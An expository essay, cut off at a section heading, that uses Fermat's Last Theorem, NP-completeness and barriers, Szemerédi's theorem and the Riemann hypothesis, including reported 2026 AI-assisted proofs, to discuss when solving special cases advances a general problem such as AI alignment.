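# When Special Cases Lead to General Solutions: Lessons from Mathematics and Complexity Theory for AI Alignment

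## Special cases, Pólya's advice, and the question for AI alignment

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when those systems are more capable than the people who oversee them. The problem covers every such system, including ones that nobody has built yet. Nobody knows how to solve all of it at once, so researchers work on smaller versions. Some take apart networks small enough to understand, or plant a known flaw in a model and see whether a colleague can find it. Others prove theorems about idealised agents with simple goals. Many of these efforts solve the smaller problem, but researchers disagree, sometimes sharply, about which of them bring a solution to the full problem any closer. Some think a method that works on today's models can be built on. Others expect the hard part to appear only in systems that can outthink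 their overseers, and doubt that a method tested without such systems addresses it at all.

For centuries, mathematicians have worked on special cases in the hope of finding general solutions, and we can look up what they knew at each stage and what happened afterwards. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require, also offers a rarer kind of evidence, theorems showing that a whole family of methods cannot succeed. Neither field closely matches alignment, which, unlike a mathematical problem, does not yet have an exact statement.

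### Four ways to shrink a problem

Fermat's Last Theorem is a convenient example because it is easy to state and because mathematicians tried nearly every kind of simplification on it. Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in nonzero whole numbers when n is greater than 2, and that he had a proof too long to fit in the margin. When n = 2 there are many solutions, such as 3² + 4² = 5². Nobody has found Fermat's proof. Much of modern number theory grew out of attempts to prove the theorem, according to *A report on Wiles' Cambridge lectures*, Rubin and Silverberg's guide for non-experts to the work that finally settled it.

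The general problem is the full statement, for every n above 2 and all whole numbers. A restricted result is about an easier version, and there are four ways to get one.

The most obvious way is to cover fewer cases, for instance only n = 3, which gives a special case in the strict sense. Another way is to add an assumption. Early in the nineteenth century, Sophie Germain assumed that the exponent, a prime p, divides none of a, b and c, and showed that there are then no solutions whenever 2p + 1 is also prime. A third way is to settle for a weaker conclusion. A theorem that Gerd Faltings proved in 1983 implies that for each n above 3 the equation has at most finitely many solutions without a common factor. This is much weaker than showing that there are none, but it holds for all those exponents at once.

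The last way is to move the question to another setting, which gives an analogue that is neither a generalization nor a special case of the original. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem has a proof of a few lines if whole numbers are replaced by polynomials. In the early 1980s, Walter Stothers and R. C. Mason independently showed that if three polynomials without a common factor satisfy A + B = C, and are not all constants, then the largest of their degrees is smaller than the number of distinct roots of A, B and C combined. Now let A = aⁿ, B = bⁿ and C = cⁿ, and let d be the largest degree among a, b and c. The largest degree among A, B and C is nd. Raising a polynomial to a power gives it no new roots, so there are at most 3d distinct roots. Hence nd < 3d, and n is less than 3. For whole numbers the corresponding inequality is the abc conjecture, which is much harder, and the eventual proof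 of Fermat's Last Theorem did not use it.

A restricted result is a stepping stone if someone uses its statement or method to solve the general problem, and a dead end if its method cannot be extended that far. It is usually hard to tell at the time which one you have.

### Fermat's Last Theorem, one exponent at a time

If n = 4k, then any solution for the exponent n gives a solution for the exponent 4, because a⁴ᵏ = (aᵏ)⁴, and the same goes for b and c. The same argument works for n = pk, where p is an odd prime. Every whole number above 2 is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime, so it is enough to solve the problem for the exponent 4 and the odd primes. This is a reduction, meaning a proof that solving one problem is enough to solve another.

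Fermat's own methods prove the case of exponent 4. From any supposed solution he could build a smaller one, and repeating this would give an endless decreasing sequence of positive whole numbers, which is impossible. Over two centuries, mathematicians dealt with only three odd primes. Leonhard Euler published an argument for 3 in 1770, Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet and Adrien-Marie Legendre dealt with 5 around 1825, and Gabriel Lamé dealt with 7 in 1839. Each proof needed algebra specific to its exponent, and the work grew quickly. Dirichlet had published a proof for 14 in 1832, seven years before Lamé's proof for 7. The case of 14 follows from the case of 7, so his publishing the weaker result suggests how hard 7 was.

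Ernst Kummer, around 1850, handled a great many primes with one argument. It starts from a factorisation. Let ζ be a complex number, other than 1, whose pth power is 1. Then aᵖ + bᵖ splits into p factors:

(a + b)(a + ζb)(a + ζ²b) ⋯ (a + ζᵖ⁻¹b) = cᵖ

If several whole numbers, no two of which share a factor, multiply to a pth power, then each of them is a pth power, apart from a possible minus sign. This is true because whole numbers break into primes in only one way. If the enlarged system containing ζ also had unique factorisation, a contradiction would follow and the theorem would be proved for p. But unique factorisation fails in some of these systems, first at p = 23. Kummer invented "ideal numbers", which restore unique factorisation, and a whole number, now called the class number, that measures how far the original system is from having it. His argument works whenever p does not divide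 the class number, and such primes are called regular. For p = 23 the class number is 3, so 23 is regular and Kummer's proof covers it even though unique factorisation fails. For p = 37 the class number is 37, so the argument fails. The only other primes below 100 for which it fails are 59 and 67.

It was hard to say how much of the problem Kummer had solved. K. L. Jensen proved in 1915 that there are infinitely many irregular primes, but when the full theorem was proved, nobody had shown that there are infinitely many regular ones. A plausible estimate is that regular primes make up about 61% of all primes. Later workers found criteria that could settle individual irregular primes, and computers applied them. Rubin and Silverberg record that by 1993 one could assume that a counterexample had a prime exponent above four million. This work settled more cases but did not lead to a proof for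 every prime. Kummer's approach stalled as a method, though no theorem shows that it had to.

Kummer's ideal numbers, however, grew into the modern theory of ideals, a basic tool of number theory. In *P ?= NP*, a survey of that problem, the computer scientist Aaronson (2017) remarks that around 1900 mathematicians were laying the foundations of algebraic number theory, partly because of Fermat's problem, and that these foundations eventually led to the proof. In 1900, judging Kummer's theorem by the number of exponents it covered would have missed the algebra, which was the more useful part.

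### A special case of a different conjecture

The successful proof of Fermat's Last Theorem began with a question that had no visible connection to it. In 1955 Yutaka Taniyama posed some problems that Goro Shimura sharpened in the early 1960s into the conjecture that every elliptic curve over the rational numbers is modular.

An elliptic curve of this kind has an equation such as y² = x³ + a₂x² + a₄x + a₆, with whole-number coefficients and no repeated root on the right. For each prime q, we can count the solutions in arithmetic modulo q, add one for a "point at infinity", and subtract the total from q + 1 to get a number. The curve is modular if there is a single modular form, a highly symmetric function of a complex variable, whose qth coefficient equals this number for all but finitely many primes q.

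In 1985 Gerhard Frey gave a lecture that tied the two problems together. Suppose Fermat's equation did have a solution for some prime exponent p, and use it to write down the curve

y² = x(x + aᵖ)(x − bᵖ).

Frey claimed that such a strange curve could not be modular. Kenneth Ribet proved this shortly afterwards, following ideas of Jean-Pierre Serre. So if every elliptic curve is modular, Frey's curve cannot exist, and neither can the solution. Rubin and Silverberg credit Yves Hellegouarch with connecting the curve to Fermat's equation in the late 1960s, but he used results about Fermat's problem to study elliptic curves, rather than the reverse.

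Frey's curves are semistable, which means roughly that if a curve becomes singular modulo a prime, it does so in the mildest way, by crossing itself at a point instead of forming a sharp cusp. Ribet concluded in *Galois representations and modular forms* that the semistable case of the conjecture is therefore enough to imply Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles set out to prove that special case.

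Wiles's argument also relies on special cases. For a prime p, a curve's numbers may agree with the coefficients of some modular form up to multiples of p, which is much weaker than exact agreement. Wiles's central idea was a lifting theorem, which shows that, under certain conditions, this weaker agreement implies that the curve is modular. To apply it, he first had to establish the weaker agreement for some p. Nobody knew how to do this for a general p, but a theorem of Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell does it for p = 3. When one of the lifting theorem's conditions fails at 3, Wiles uses 5 instead. He finds a second semistable curve that matches the first up to multiples of 5 and satisfies the condition at 3. The argument at 3 shows that the second curve is modular, so the first agrees with a modular form up to multiples of 5, as the lifting theorem requires at 5. Number theorists already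 knew that the few curves for which both primes fail are modular.

Wiles announced the result in Cambridge on 23 June 1993. That December he acknowledged that one calculation was incomplete. He repaired the proof with his former student Richard Taylor, and it appeared in 1995. Rubin and Silverberg note that even before the repair, the work had produced the first infinite family of modular elliptic curves that are essentially different from one another. *Understanding Fermat's Last Theorem's Proofs* (2025) points out that Wiles's theorem doesn't depend on Frey's curve, which helps explain why mathematicians kept extending it. Using Wiles's ideas, Christophe Breuil, Brian Conrad, Fred Diamond and Taylor completed the proof of the conjecture for all elliptic curves over the rationals, and their final paper came out in 2001. The result is now called the modularity theorem (*Andrew Wiles' Proof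 of Fermat's Last Theorem*, 2023). Kevin Buzzard's survey *Potential modularity* (2011) covers its generalisation to number systems beyond the rationals, where much was still open when he wrote.

In September 2026 an internal Anthropic model produced a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, over 13 million lines long, that the proof-checking program Lean accepts. Buzzard, who had been working on a formal proof himself, explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the proof's main argument covers only prime exponents of 17 and up. The smaller odd primes are all regular, so the proof handles them with Kummer's theorem, which another team had already put into Lean. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, compared parts of the proof with the original papers and found that some of the intermediate theorems cover only Frey curves, which is enough to prove Fermat's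 Last Theorem.

### Pólya's advice

The mathematician George Pólya tried to write down how people find proofs. *How to Solve It* (Pólya, 1945) advises anyone stuck on a problem to look for a more accessible related one, which may be more special, more general, or analogous. In the foreword to the 2004 edition, John Conway passes on a blunter version: "there is an easier problem you can't solve: find it."

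Pólya calls the substitute an auxiliary problem, one that we take up in the hope that it will help with another. We may be able to use its result, or only its method. He warns that work on the auxiliary problem takes time from the original, and that the effort may be lost if the investigation fails.

In Pólya's example of specialization, two ships each sail a straight course at constant speed, and the task is to find how close they come. Suppose ship B starts 10 km east of ship A, A sails east and B sails north, both at 20 km/h. The problem is easy in the special case where B lies at anchor, because the answer is then the perpendicular distance from B to A's course. The general case reduces to this one because adding the same motion to both ships leaves the distance between them unchanged. If we add 20 km/h southward to each, B stands still, A heads southeast, and the perpendicular distance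 from B to A's new course is 10/√2, or about 7.1 km. Pólya compares the special case to a stone in the middle of a creek, and is clear that it worked only because of the extra remark about relative motion. Wiles's switch from 3 to 5 plays the same role as that remark in a far harder problem.

Special cases are also useful for testing general claims. Pólya takes the claim that in any triangle the radius of the inscribed circle plus the radius of the circumscribed circle is at most the longest altitude. For an equilateral triangle the two sides are equal, so the claim holds. But if you flatten an isosceles triangle until it is almost a line, the circumscribed circle becomes enormous while the altitudes shrink to nothing. One such case refutes the claim, whereas cases that agree with a claim only make it more credible, and Pólya thought that reasonable people could differ on how much more. He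 discussed this kind of inference in the two volumes of *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954), where an early example is Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 4 is a sum of two odd primes: 6 = 3 + 3, 8 = 3 + 5, 10 = 3 + 7.

Generalization goes the opposite way. Someone looking for a plane that passes through a given line and cuts a given octahedron into two equal volumes can get lost among the faces and edges. If the question is instead about any solid with a centre of symmetry, the answer is the plane through the line and the centre. The general question is easier because it leaves out the octahedron's irrelevant details.

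Pólya calls this the inventor's paradox: the more ambitious plan may have the better chance of success. Sums of cubes show how it happens. Since 1 + 8 = 9, 1 + 8 + 27 = 36 and 1 + 8 + 27 + 64 = 100, one may guess that the sum of the first n cubes is always a perfect square. Try to prove it by induction, passing from each n to the next. We suppose that the first n cubes add up to some square s², and must show that s² + (n + 1)³ is a square too. But we know nothing about s, so we are stuck. Now claim more. The squares above are those of 3, 6 and 10, which are 1 + 2, 1 + 2 + 3 and 1 + 2 + 3 + 4, so guess that s is always 1 + 2 + ⋯ + n, which equals n(n + 1)/2. The step is then plain algebra:

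(n(n + 1)/2)² + (n + 1)³ = (n + 1)²(n² + 4n + 4)/4 = ((n + 1)(n + 2)/2)²

The stronger claim is easier to prove because each step can assume more. But Pólya says the ambitious plan must be based on some glimpse of what lies beyond the immediate problem, not on pretension.

These distinctions fit the history of Fermat's Last Theorem rather well. Pólya separates reductions that work in both directions from those that work in only one, and he thinks the one-way kind is riskier. Reducing the theorem from all exponents to 4 and the odd primes is two-way, since a solution to either problem gives a solution to the other. Reducing it to the exponent 3 alone is one-way, toward a less ambitious problem. The route through Frey's curve is one-way toward a more ambitious problem, because semistable modularity implies Fermat's Last Theorem and nobody knows how to prove the converse. Wiles proved only a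 special case of the modularity conjecture, but that conjecture is so broad that the special case was still much more than Fermat's Last Theorem required.

### When one special case contains all the others

Complexity theory can prove how a special case relates to the general problem. The length n of a question is the number of bits needed to write it down. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is at most some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ (Aaronson's survey gives the full definitions). The worry is that the number of steps grows exponentially instead. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

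P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, deciding whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbours match is an NP problem. A proposed colouring is quick to check, though finding one may take very long. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that the reverse is false, but this question, known as P versus NP, remains open. A reduction is a way to turn a fast method for one problem into a fast method for another.

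3SAT looks like a narrow puzzle. The task is to decide whether a list of conditions on true-or-false variables can all hold at once, where each condition joins at most three variables, or their opposites, with "or". In Aaronson's example, the conditions amount to requiring that at least one of x, y and z is true, at least one is false, x equals y, and y equals z, which is impossible. In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently showed that every problem in NP reduces to puzzles of this kind.

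The proof starts with the program that checks proposed solutions to an NP problem. For questions of a given length, we can write that program as a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates and give each gate its own variable. We then add conditions that force each variable to equal its gate's output. For an AND gate with inputs a and b and output c, the conditions are "a or not c", "b or not c", and "c or not a or not b". Finally, we require the last gate to output "true". Some assignment meets all the conditions exactly when some proposed solution passes the check. Each condition involves at most three variables, because a gate has at most two inputs and one output, so the result is a 3SAT problem.

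A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every problem in NP reduces to it. In 1972 Richard Karp showed that several more problems are NP-complete, including the travelling salesperson problem and graph colouring. The list of NP-complete problems now covers most of the practically important NP problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would put every NP problem in P, so each of these special cases is as hard as the general problem.

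If each condition joins at most two variables instead of three, the problem becomes 2SAT, which is in P. The difficulty of 3SAT comes entirely from the third variable, and the fast algorithm for 2SAT has not helped with the rest of NP. Someone who did not know about the reductions might reasonably have called 2SAT good progress toward 3SAT, since the two problems have the same form and differ by a single number.

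Reductions show when a special case is enough. Complexity theorists also have results of the opposite kind, called barriers, which show that no proof of a given kind can settle a given question. Two of the best-known barriers for P versus NP concern relativizing arguments and natural proofs, two large classes that include much of what people had tried. A barrier leaves the question itself open, since P may still differ from NP and somebody may still prove it by other means. But it does prove that a stalled method cannot succeed, and nobody ever had such a proof for Kummer's method at the prime 37.

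## Arithmetic progressions: from three terms to any number

The first successful method for studying evenly spaced numbers stalled early, as Kummer's did. But mathematicians found an example that showed which step had failed, and the example later helped one of them fix it.

An arithmetic progression is a sequence of evenly spaced numbers, such as 5, 11, 17, 23, 29. In 1936 Paul Erdős and Pál Turán conjectured that any set containing a positive proportion of the whole numbers contains progressions of every length. Endre Szemerédi proved this in 1975. The finite form of his theorem is that, for any length k and any proportion δ > 0, every subset of {1, …, N} with at least δN members contains a k-term progression once N is large enough. Any two numbers form a progression, so the first nontrivial case is k = 3, which Klaus Roth proved in 1953. The history therefore begins with a clear example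 of Pólya's specialization.

A set chosen by coin flips contains plenty of progressions, and so does a regular set such as the multiples of 100. The hard cases are sets that are neither random nor regular, but Roth found a way to treat every set as one or the other.

### Roth's argument for three terms

Progressions are easiest to count modulo an odd number N, as on a clock with N hours. A progression may then wrap past the end, but this is only a minor technical problem. In a talk recorded in *Szemerédi's Theorem and Inverse Theory of the Gowers Norms* (2023), Freddie Manners avoids the wrapping by placing {1, …, N} on a clock with between 2N and 4N hours.

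Let A be a set of density δ, meaning that it contains a proportion δ of the N numbers. Pick a starting point x and a step d at random. If A were a random set, x, x + d and x + 2d would all lie in it with probability about δ³. To see how far the true figure can stray from this, Roth used the Fourier coefficients of A,

Â(r) = (1/N) × the sum of e^(−2πirx/N) over all x in A.

Â(r) is large when the members of A bunch together along a wave that completes r cycles between 0 and N. For r = 0 it equals δ. The share of pairs (x, d) that give a progression inside A equals the sum of Â(r)²Â(−2r) over all r. The r = 0 term is δ³, the value expected by chance, and the rest is error. The squares |Â(r)|² add up to δ. So if no coefficient other than Â(0) is larger than δ²/2, the error is at most δ²/2 × δ = δ³/2, and A has at least half the progressions expected by chance. Progressions with d = 0 don't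 count, but they come from only a share δ/N of all pairs, so A must contain a progression with d ≠ 0 once N is larger than 2/δ².

Suppose instead that some other coefficient is larger than δ²/2. The numbers ending in 1, 2 or 3 are a simple example. They have density 0.3 and follow a wave of period ten, and along the progression 1, 11, 21, … their density is 1. In general the increase is smaller. Roth cut {1, …, N} into progressions of length roughly √N, along each of which the wave hardly changes, and showed that A has density at least δ + cδ² on one of them, for some fixed c > 0. He could then treat that piece as a new, shorter {1, …, N} and repeat the argument with a denser set. Since the density can't exceed 1, the number of repeats is at most a constant times 1/δ, and the process must end in the first case, which gives a three-term progression.

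Each round shrinks N to about its square root, so N has to start out enormous to still be large enough after the last round. It follows that a set without three-term progressions has density at most a constant divided by log log N.

### Where four terms break it

Only the second half of this argument, moving to a piece where the set is denser, works for progressions of any length. For four terms, the sum that counts progressions runs over pairs of frequencies instead of single ones, and knowing that the squares add up to δ is no longer enough to bound it. A single family of sets shows that no cleverer estimate can fix this.

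Let N be a large prime, choose an interval of length δN, and let A consist of every x for which x² mod N lies in the interval. The remainders of squares are so evenly scattered that A has density about δ, and all its Fourier coefficients apart from Â(0) are tiny, at most about (log N)/√N. By Roth's calculation, three-term progressions make up a share of about δ³, as in a random set. But for every x and d,

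x² − 3(x + d)² + 3(x + 2d)² − (x + 3d)² = 0,

so the first three squares determine the fourth. Measure the position of each square from the middle of the interval, in units of the interval's length. If the first three squares lie in the interval, their positions a, b and c are spread evenly and independently between −1/2 and 1/2, and the fourth square is at a − 3b + 3c. A short integral shows that this falls between −1/2 and 1/2 with probability 8/27. Four-term progressions therefore make up a share of about (8/27)δ³, when a random set would have δ⁴. With δ = 0.01, that is about 30 in every 100 million pairs (x, d), against an expected one.

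Roth's method would need small Fourier coefficients to guarantee roughly the number of four-term progressions expected by chance, and the example shows that they do not. However, the set in the example has too many progressions, whereas a set that threatened Szemerédi's theorem would have too few. Timothy Gowers, who had used an example of this type in the 1990s, writes in *A uniform set with fewer than expected arithmetic progressions of length 4* (2020) that he once thought it would be routine to convert it into one with too few. This turned out to be harder than he expected, but he constructed a set of density about one half with tiny Fourier coefficients and too few four-term progressions.

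Mathematicians call such an example an obstruction. It is much weaker than a barrier, because it refutes one lemma and leaves every other approach open, including those that keep most of the old proof. It is also more useful for finding a better lemma, because it shows the structure that the better lemma must detect. Here the structure is quadratic, and Fourier coefficients do not detect it because they compare a set with waves of constant frequency.

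### Three ways round

Szemerédi gave the first proofs beyond three terms, for four terms in 1969 and for every length in 1975. Instead of repairing Roth's method, he used a long combinatorial argument that *Sparse graph counting and Kelley-Meka bounds for binary systems* (2023) calls "a completely new approach". The argument relied on two tools. Van der Waerden's theorem, from 1927, states that if you colour the whole numbers with finitely many colours, some colour contains progressions of every length. The regularity lemma, which Szemerédi introduced for this proof, states that any large network can be divided into a limited number of groups so that the links between most pairs of groups look random. In *Improved Bounds for Szemerédi's Theorem*, Leng, Sah and Sawhney (2024) trace the extreme weakness of the resulting bound on density to these two tools.

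Hillel Furstenberg's 1977 proof used ergodic theory, the study of systems that evolve by repeating one step. He translated the set into an event in such a system and showed that if the event has positive probability, then for any k there is a time n > 0 such that the event has a positive chance of occurring at all of the times 0, n, 2n, …, (k − 1)n. This gives a k-term progression with step n in the original set.

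The third way started from a different proof of Roth's theorem, which Imre Ruzsa and Szemerédi found in the 1970s. Take three groups of M points, each numbered 0 to M − 1, with M odd, and do all arithmetic modulo M. Link x in the first group to y in the second if y − x is in A, link y to z in the third if z − y is in A, and link x to z if half of z − x is in A. In a triangle, half of z − x is the average of the other two differences, so these three members of A form a progression. The trivial progressions with step 0 give δM² triangles, no two of which share a link, so destroying them all means removing at least δM² links. The regularity lemma implies that if a network has few triangles, removing a small number of well-chosen links destroys them all. This network must therefore have far more than δM² triangles, and most of them come from progressions with a nonzero step.

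This proof also does not work for four terms. Extending it requires a regularity lemma for hypergraphs whose edges join three points instead of two, which researchers worked out only in the 2000s. Tao (2006), in *A quantitative ergodic theory proof of Szemerédi's theorem*, counted essentially four known proofs of the general theorem, and the one that grew out of the triangle argument was the newest. Both proofs of the special case were eventually extended, but only after decades, and each needed a new tool to handle the fourth term.

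In 1977 it would have been reasonable to call Roth's method a dead end. Two people had solved the general problem without it, and mathematicians understood why it failed.

### Gowers's repair

The newer proofs gave no sensible estimate of how large N must be. Gowers, in *Fourier Analysis and Szemerédi's Theorem*, his 1998 account of the work, gives this as the reason for going back to Roth. He kept Roth's two-case structure and replaced the test for randomness.

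Let f(x) be 1 − δ if x is in A and −δ if it is not, so that f averages to zero. Gowers's first uniformity norm, written U², comes from parallelograms:

(U² norm of f)⁴ = the average of f(x) f(x + h₁) f(x + h₂) f(x + h₁ + h₂) over all x, h₁ and h₂.

For a random set, the four factors are nearly independent and the average is close to zero. This average is Roth's test in another form. Gowers (2008) explains in *What Is Quadratic Fourier Analysis?* that if the U² norm of a function with values between −1 and 1 is at least c, then one of its Fourier coefficients is at least c² in size. The new form is useful because it can be made stricter. The U³ norm uses a third step h₃ and multiplies f over the eight corners of a cube, and U⁴ uses sixteen corners.

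The quadratic example has a large U³ norm because the squares of a cube's corners are related. In the cube that starts at 1 and has steps 1, 2 and 3, adding an even number of steps gives the corners 1, 4, 5 and 6, and adding an odd number gives 2, 3, 4 and 7. The squares in each group add up to 78. The two sums are equal for every cube, so seven of the squares determine the eighth and the factors are not independent. Parallelograms have no such relation. For example, the sums for 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 1 + 16 = 17 and 4 + 9 = 13.

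Gowers proved that a set with a small U³ norm has about as many four-term progressions as a random set of the same density, and that the Uᵏ⁻¹ norm does the same for k terms. That restored the first half of Roth's argument. For the second half he had to show that a set with a large norm is denser on some shorter progression, and this was most of the work. If the U³ norm is large, then for many shifts h the product f(x)f(x + h) has a large Fourier coefficient at a frequency that depends on h. Gowers used Freiman's theorem, which describes the structure of sets with few distinct sums, to show that this frequency varies with h in a partly linear way. The model case is x², where (x + h)² − x² = 2hx + h² has frequency proportional to h. He then showed that f follows quadratic patterns on pieces of the clock. A quadratic pattern stays nearly constant along suitable shorter progressions, so A is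 denser on one of them, and the process can repeat.

In 1998, 45 years after Roth's proof, Gowers extended Roth's method to four-term progressions. He wrote that the approach would "probably do the same for general k", and he published the full proof in 2001. It shows that a subset of {1, ..., N} without k-term progressions has density at most about 1/(log log N)^c, where c is a tiny positive number depending on k. This was the first reasonable bound for five or more terms.

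### Primes and better bounds

Szemerédi's theorem does not cover the primes, which have density zero because only about one in log N of the numbers near N is prime. In 2004 Ben Green and Terence Tao proved that the primes still contain progressions of every length. They placed the primes inside a larger set of numbers without small prime factors, where the primes make up a positive proportion, and showed that this set is random enough for a version of Szemerédi's theorem to hold inside it. Their proof takes Szemerédi's theorem as given, so it does not depend on how that theorem is proved.

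Other work has tried to find how dense a set without progressions can be. In 1946, Felix Behrend constructed a large set with no three-term progressions. A line meets a sphere in at most two points, so no three points on a sphere are evenly spaced along a line. Behrend took points on a high-dimensional sphere and turned them into whole numbers by reading their coordinates as digits. His set has density about exp(−C√(log N)), where C is a constant. Upper bounds remained far above this until 2023, when the computer scientists Zander Kelley and Raghu Meka proved an upper bound of exp(−c(log N)^(1/12)). They still moved to a piece where the set is denser, but found it by studying how unevenly the differences between the set's members are distributed. Thomas Bloom and Olof Sisask raised the exponent to 1/9, and Raghavan (2026), in *Improved Bounds for 3-Progressions*, raised it to just under 1/6.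 Behrend's example shows that the exponent cannot go above 1/2, and Raghavan says it is unclear whether a proof in Roth's style can get that far.

Much of this progress came from first studying an analogue of the problem, in which strings of n digits, added digit by digit without carrying, replace the whole numbers. Bloom and Sisask (2023), in *The Kelley–Meka bounds for sets free of three-term arithmetic progressions*, explain the proof for the analogue before turning to whole numbers, because that version is much simpler and already contains all the important new ideas. The strongest bounds for the analogue come from another technique, the polynomial method, which nobody knows how to adapt to whole numbers.

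Bounds for longer progressions lagged behind. Green and Tao brought the four-term bound down to 1/(log N)^c in 2017, and Leng and colleagues proved a bound of exp(−(log log N)^c) for five or more terms in 2024. The 2024 proof used Roth's scheme with a much sharper account of which patterns make a Gowers norm large. *Roth-type theorems in additive combinatorics* (2025) reports that, as of December 2025, nobody had a bound better than 1/log N for any length above three.

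That threshold matters because Erdős conjectured that a set contains progressions of every length if the reciprocals of its members add up to infinity. The members between 2ʲ and 2ʲ⁺¹ add at most about the set's density in that range to the sum. If a set without k-term progressions had density 1/log N, these contributions would shrink like 1/j, whose sum is infinite. A slightly better bound on the density makes the sum finite, as the conjecture requires. The conjecture was among the 68 open problems in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark for AI models. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, including a proof of the conjecture by an internal model. According to Xie's survey of the release, *What the Machine Invented* (2026), the proof bounds the density by exp(−c(log N)^ε) for every length k, where c and ε are positive and depend on k. Kelley and Meka had reached a bound of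 this form for three terms, and the proof builds on the theorem about Gowers norms by Leng and colleagues. The reciprocals of the primes add up to infinity, as Euler knew, so Green and Tao's theorem is now a special case of this result.

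## The Riemann hypothesis: checked cases, weaker statements and an analogue

In the work on progressions, some of the ideas that succeeded for strings of digits were extended to the whole numbers almost at once. The Riemann hypothesis also has an easier analogue, which André Weil proved in the 1940s, but the hypothesis itself stayed open for about eighty more years. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 together with the company's model Claude. By then mathematicians had also checked trillions of cases and proved two strong theorems that fell short of the full statement.

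The hypothesis is about the zeta function. For a complex number s whose real part is above 1, it is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + ⋯

and there is a natural way to extend it to every other s except 1. Euler found that the same function is the product of 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ) over all primes p, so it carries information about the primes. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. All its other zeros have a real part strictly between 0 and 1, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann suggested that the real part is always exactly 1/2. These zeros would then all lie on one vertical line, the critical line. (From here on, "zeros" leaves out −2, −4, −6, ….)

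Each zero affects how evenly the primes are spread. If we count primes with weight log p, a zero with real part β at height γ adds a wave of size about x^β/γ to the count at x. If the hypothesis holds, all the waves grow like √x and the number of primes stays close to its expected value. For example, there are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the standard smooth estimate, the logarithmic integral li(x), is about 130 too high. If the hypothesis holds, the error there is at most 550. A single zero with real part 0.9 would eventually cause errors of about x^0.9.

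### Twelve trillion zeros

Computers can show that a zero lies exactly on the line. A standard multiple of ζ takes only real values there, so each time it changes sign there must be a zero on the line. A separate formula gives the total number of zeros up to any height, whether or not they are on the line. If the number of zeros found from sign changes matches this total, every zero up to that height is on the line. Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian did this up to height 3 × 10¹², which covers about 12 trillion zeros, and published the result in 2021. Trudgian, in *Verifying the Riemann hypothesis to a new height*, calls it a record partial verification.

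Checked cases are weak evidence about primes because the first exception can be extremely large. *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, on the website plusbeauxjours, gives the example of li(x), which estimates the number of primes up to x. The estimate is never below the actual count up to 10¹⁹, but mathematicians have proved that it falls below the count near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶. A zero that violated the hypothesis could be just as hard to detect from the primes. Suppose one had real part 0.9 and a height just above 3 × 10¹², the limit of Platt and Trudgian's check. Its wave in the distribution of primes would be smaller than √x until x^0.4 exceeded 3 × 10¹², at about x = 10³¹.

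The November 2026 proof relies on an estimate for arbitrarily large numbers, and a finite list of zeros would not help with any step in its published outlines.

### Two thirds of the zeros

Another approach is to estimate what share of the zeros lies on the line. Let N(T) be the number of zeros with height between 0 and T, and N₀(T) the number of those on the line. G. H. Hardy proved in 1914 that infinitely many zeros are on the line, and Atle Selberg proved in 1942 that N₀(T)/N(T) stays above some positive number. Later work slowly raised that number. By 2026 it was slightly more than 5/12 (about 41.7%), a result two teams had reached independently (Ye 2026, *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*).

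In August an internal version of Claude raised it to 67.2%. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), this was a by-product of an attempt to prove the hypothesis itself. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked the model to try, and none of the 650 ideas it tried worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half directing about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros.

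The instructions for these copies required a control case, a function for which Anthropic says the hypothesis is known to fail. The control was an Epstein zeta function. One such function is the sum of 1/(m² + 5n²)ˢ over all pairs of whole numbers m and n that are not both zero. It has the same kind of symmetry about the critical line as ζ but does not factor over the primes, and some of its zeros lie off the line. Any argument for the hypothesis that uses only the symmetry would apply to both functions, so it must contain a mistake. The quadratic sets were a similar test for Roth's method.

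The new bound comes from a quadratic form that Weil studied, an expression in squares and products such as x² + 3y² or 2xy. Each zero on the line gives the form one positive square. Zeros off the line come in pairs, one on each side. A pair behaves like 2xy, which equals half of (x + y)² minus half of (x − y)², so its two zeros contribute only one positive square and one negative square. In outline, Claude used two averages over the zeros to show that the form has many positive squares, which limits the number of pairs.

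Most of the ingredients were old. Hugh Montgomery found a way to calculate such averages in 1973, but had to assume the Riemann hypothesis. Later mathematicians removed that assumption, and Enrico Bombieri studied Weil's form in 2000. Lamzouri (2026), in *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*, soon replaced Claude's matrices with a single shorter inequality. Ye gave another proof from two older papers and asked whether somebody could have combined them 26 years before Claude did.

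Even showing that 100% of the zeros lie on the line would not have proved the hypothesis, because one exception makes it false, and a 100% share of an infinite collection can leave out infinitely many members. For example, there are about 7 × 10²⁰ zeros up to height 10²⁰. If √T of the zeros up to height T were off the line, ten billion of these would be exceptions, but the share on the line would still tend to 100% as T grew. Harald Bohr and Edmund Landau had already proved in 1914 that 100% of the zeros, in this sense, lie within any fixed distance of the line, however small.

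Anthropic said in August that it did not expect these techniques to prove the hypothesis, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged that the problem was no closer to a solution. The outlines of the November proof do not use these techniques, so both were right about the method. The closest link between the techniques and the proof is Weil's form. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that this form is never negative, and Alpöge lists a determinant argument for one instance of that claim among the steps that led to the proof.

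### A strip without zeros

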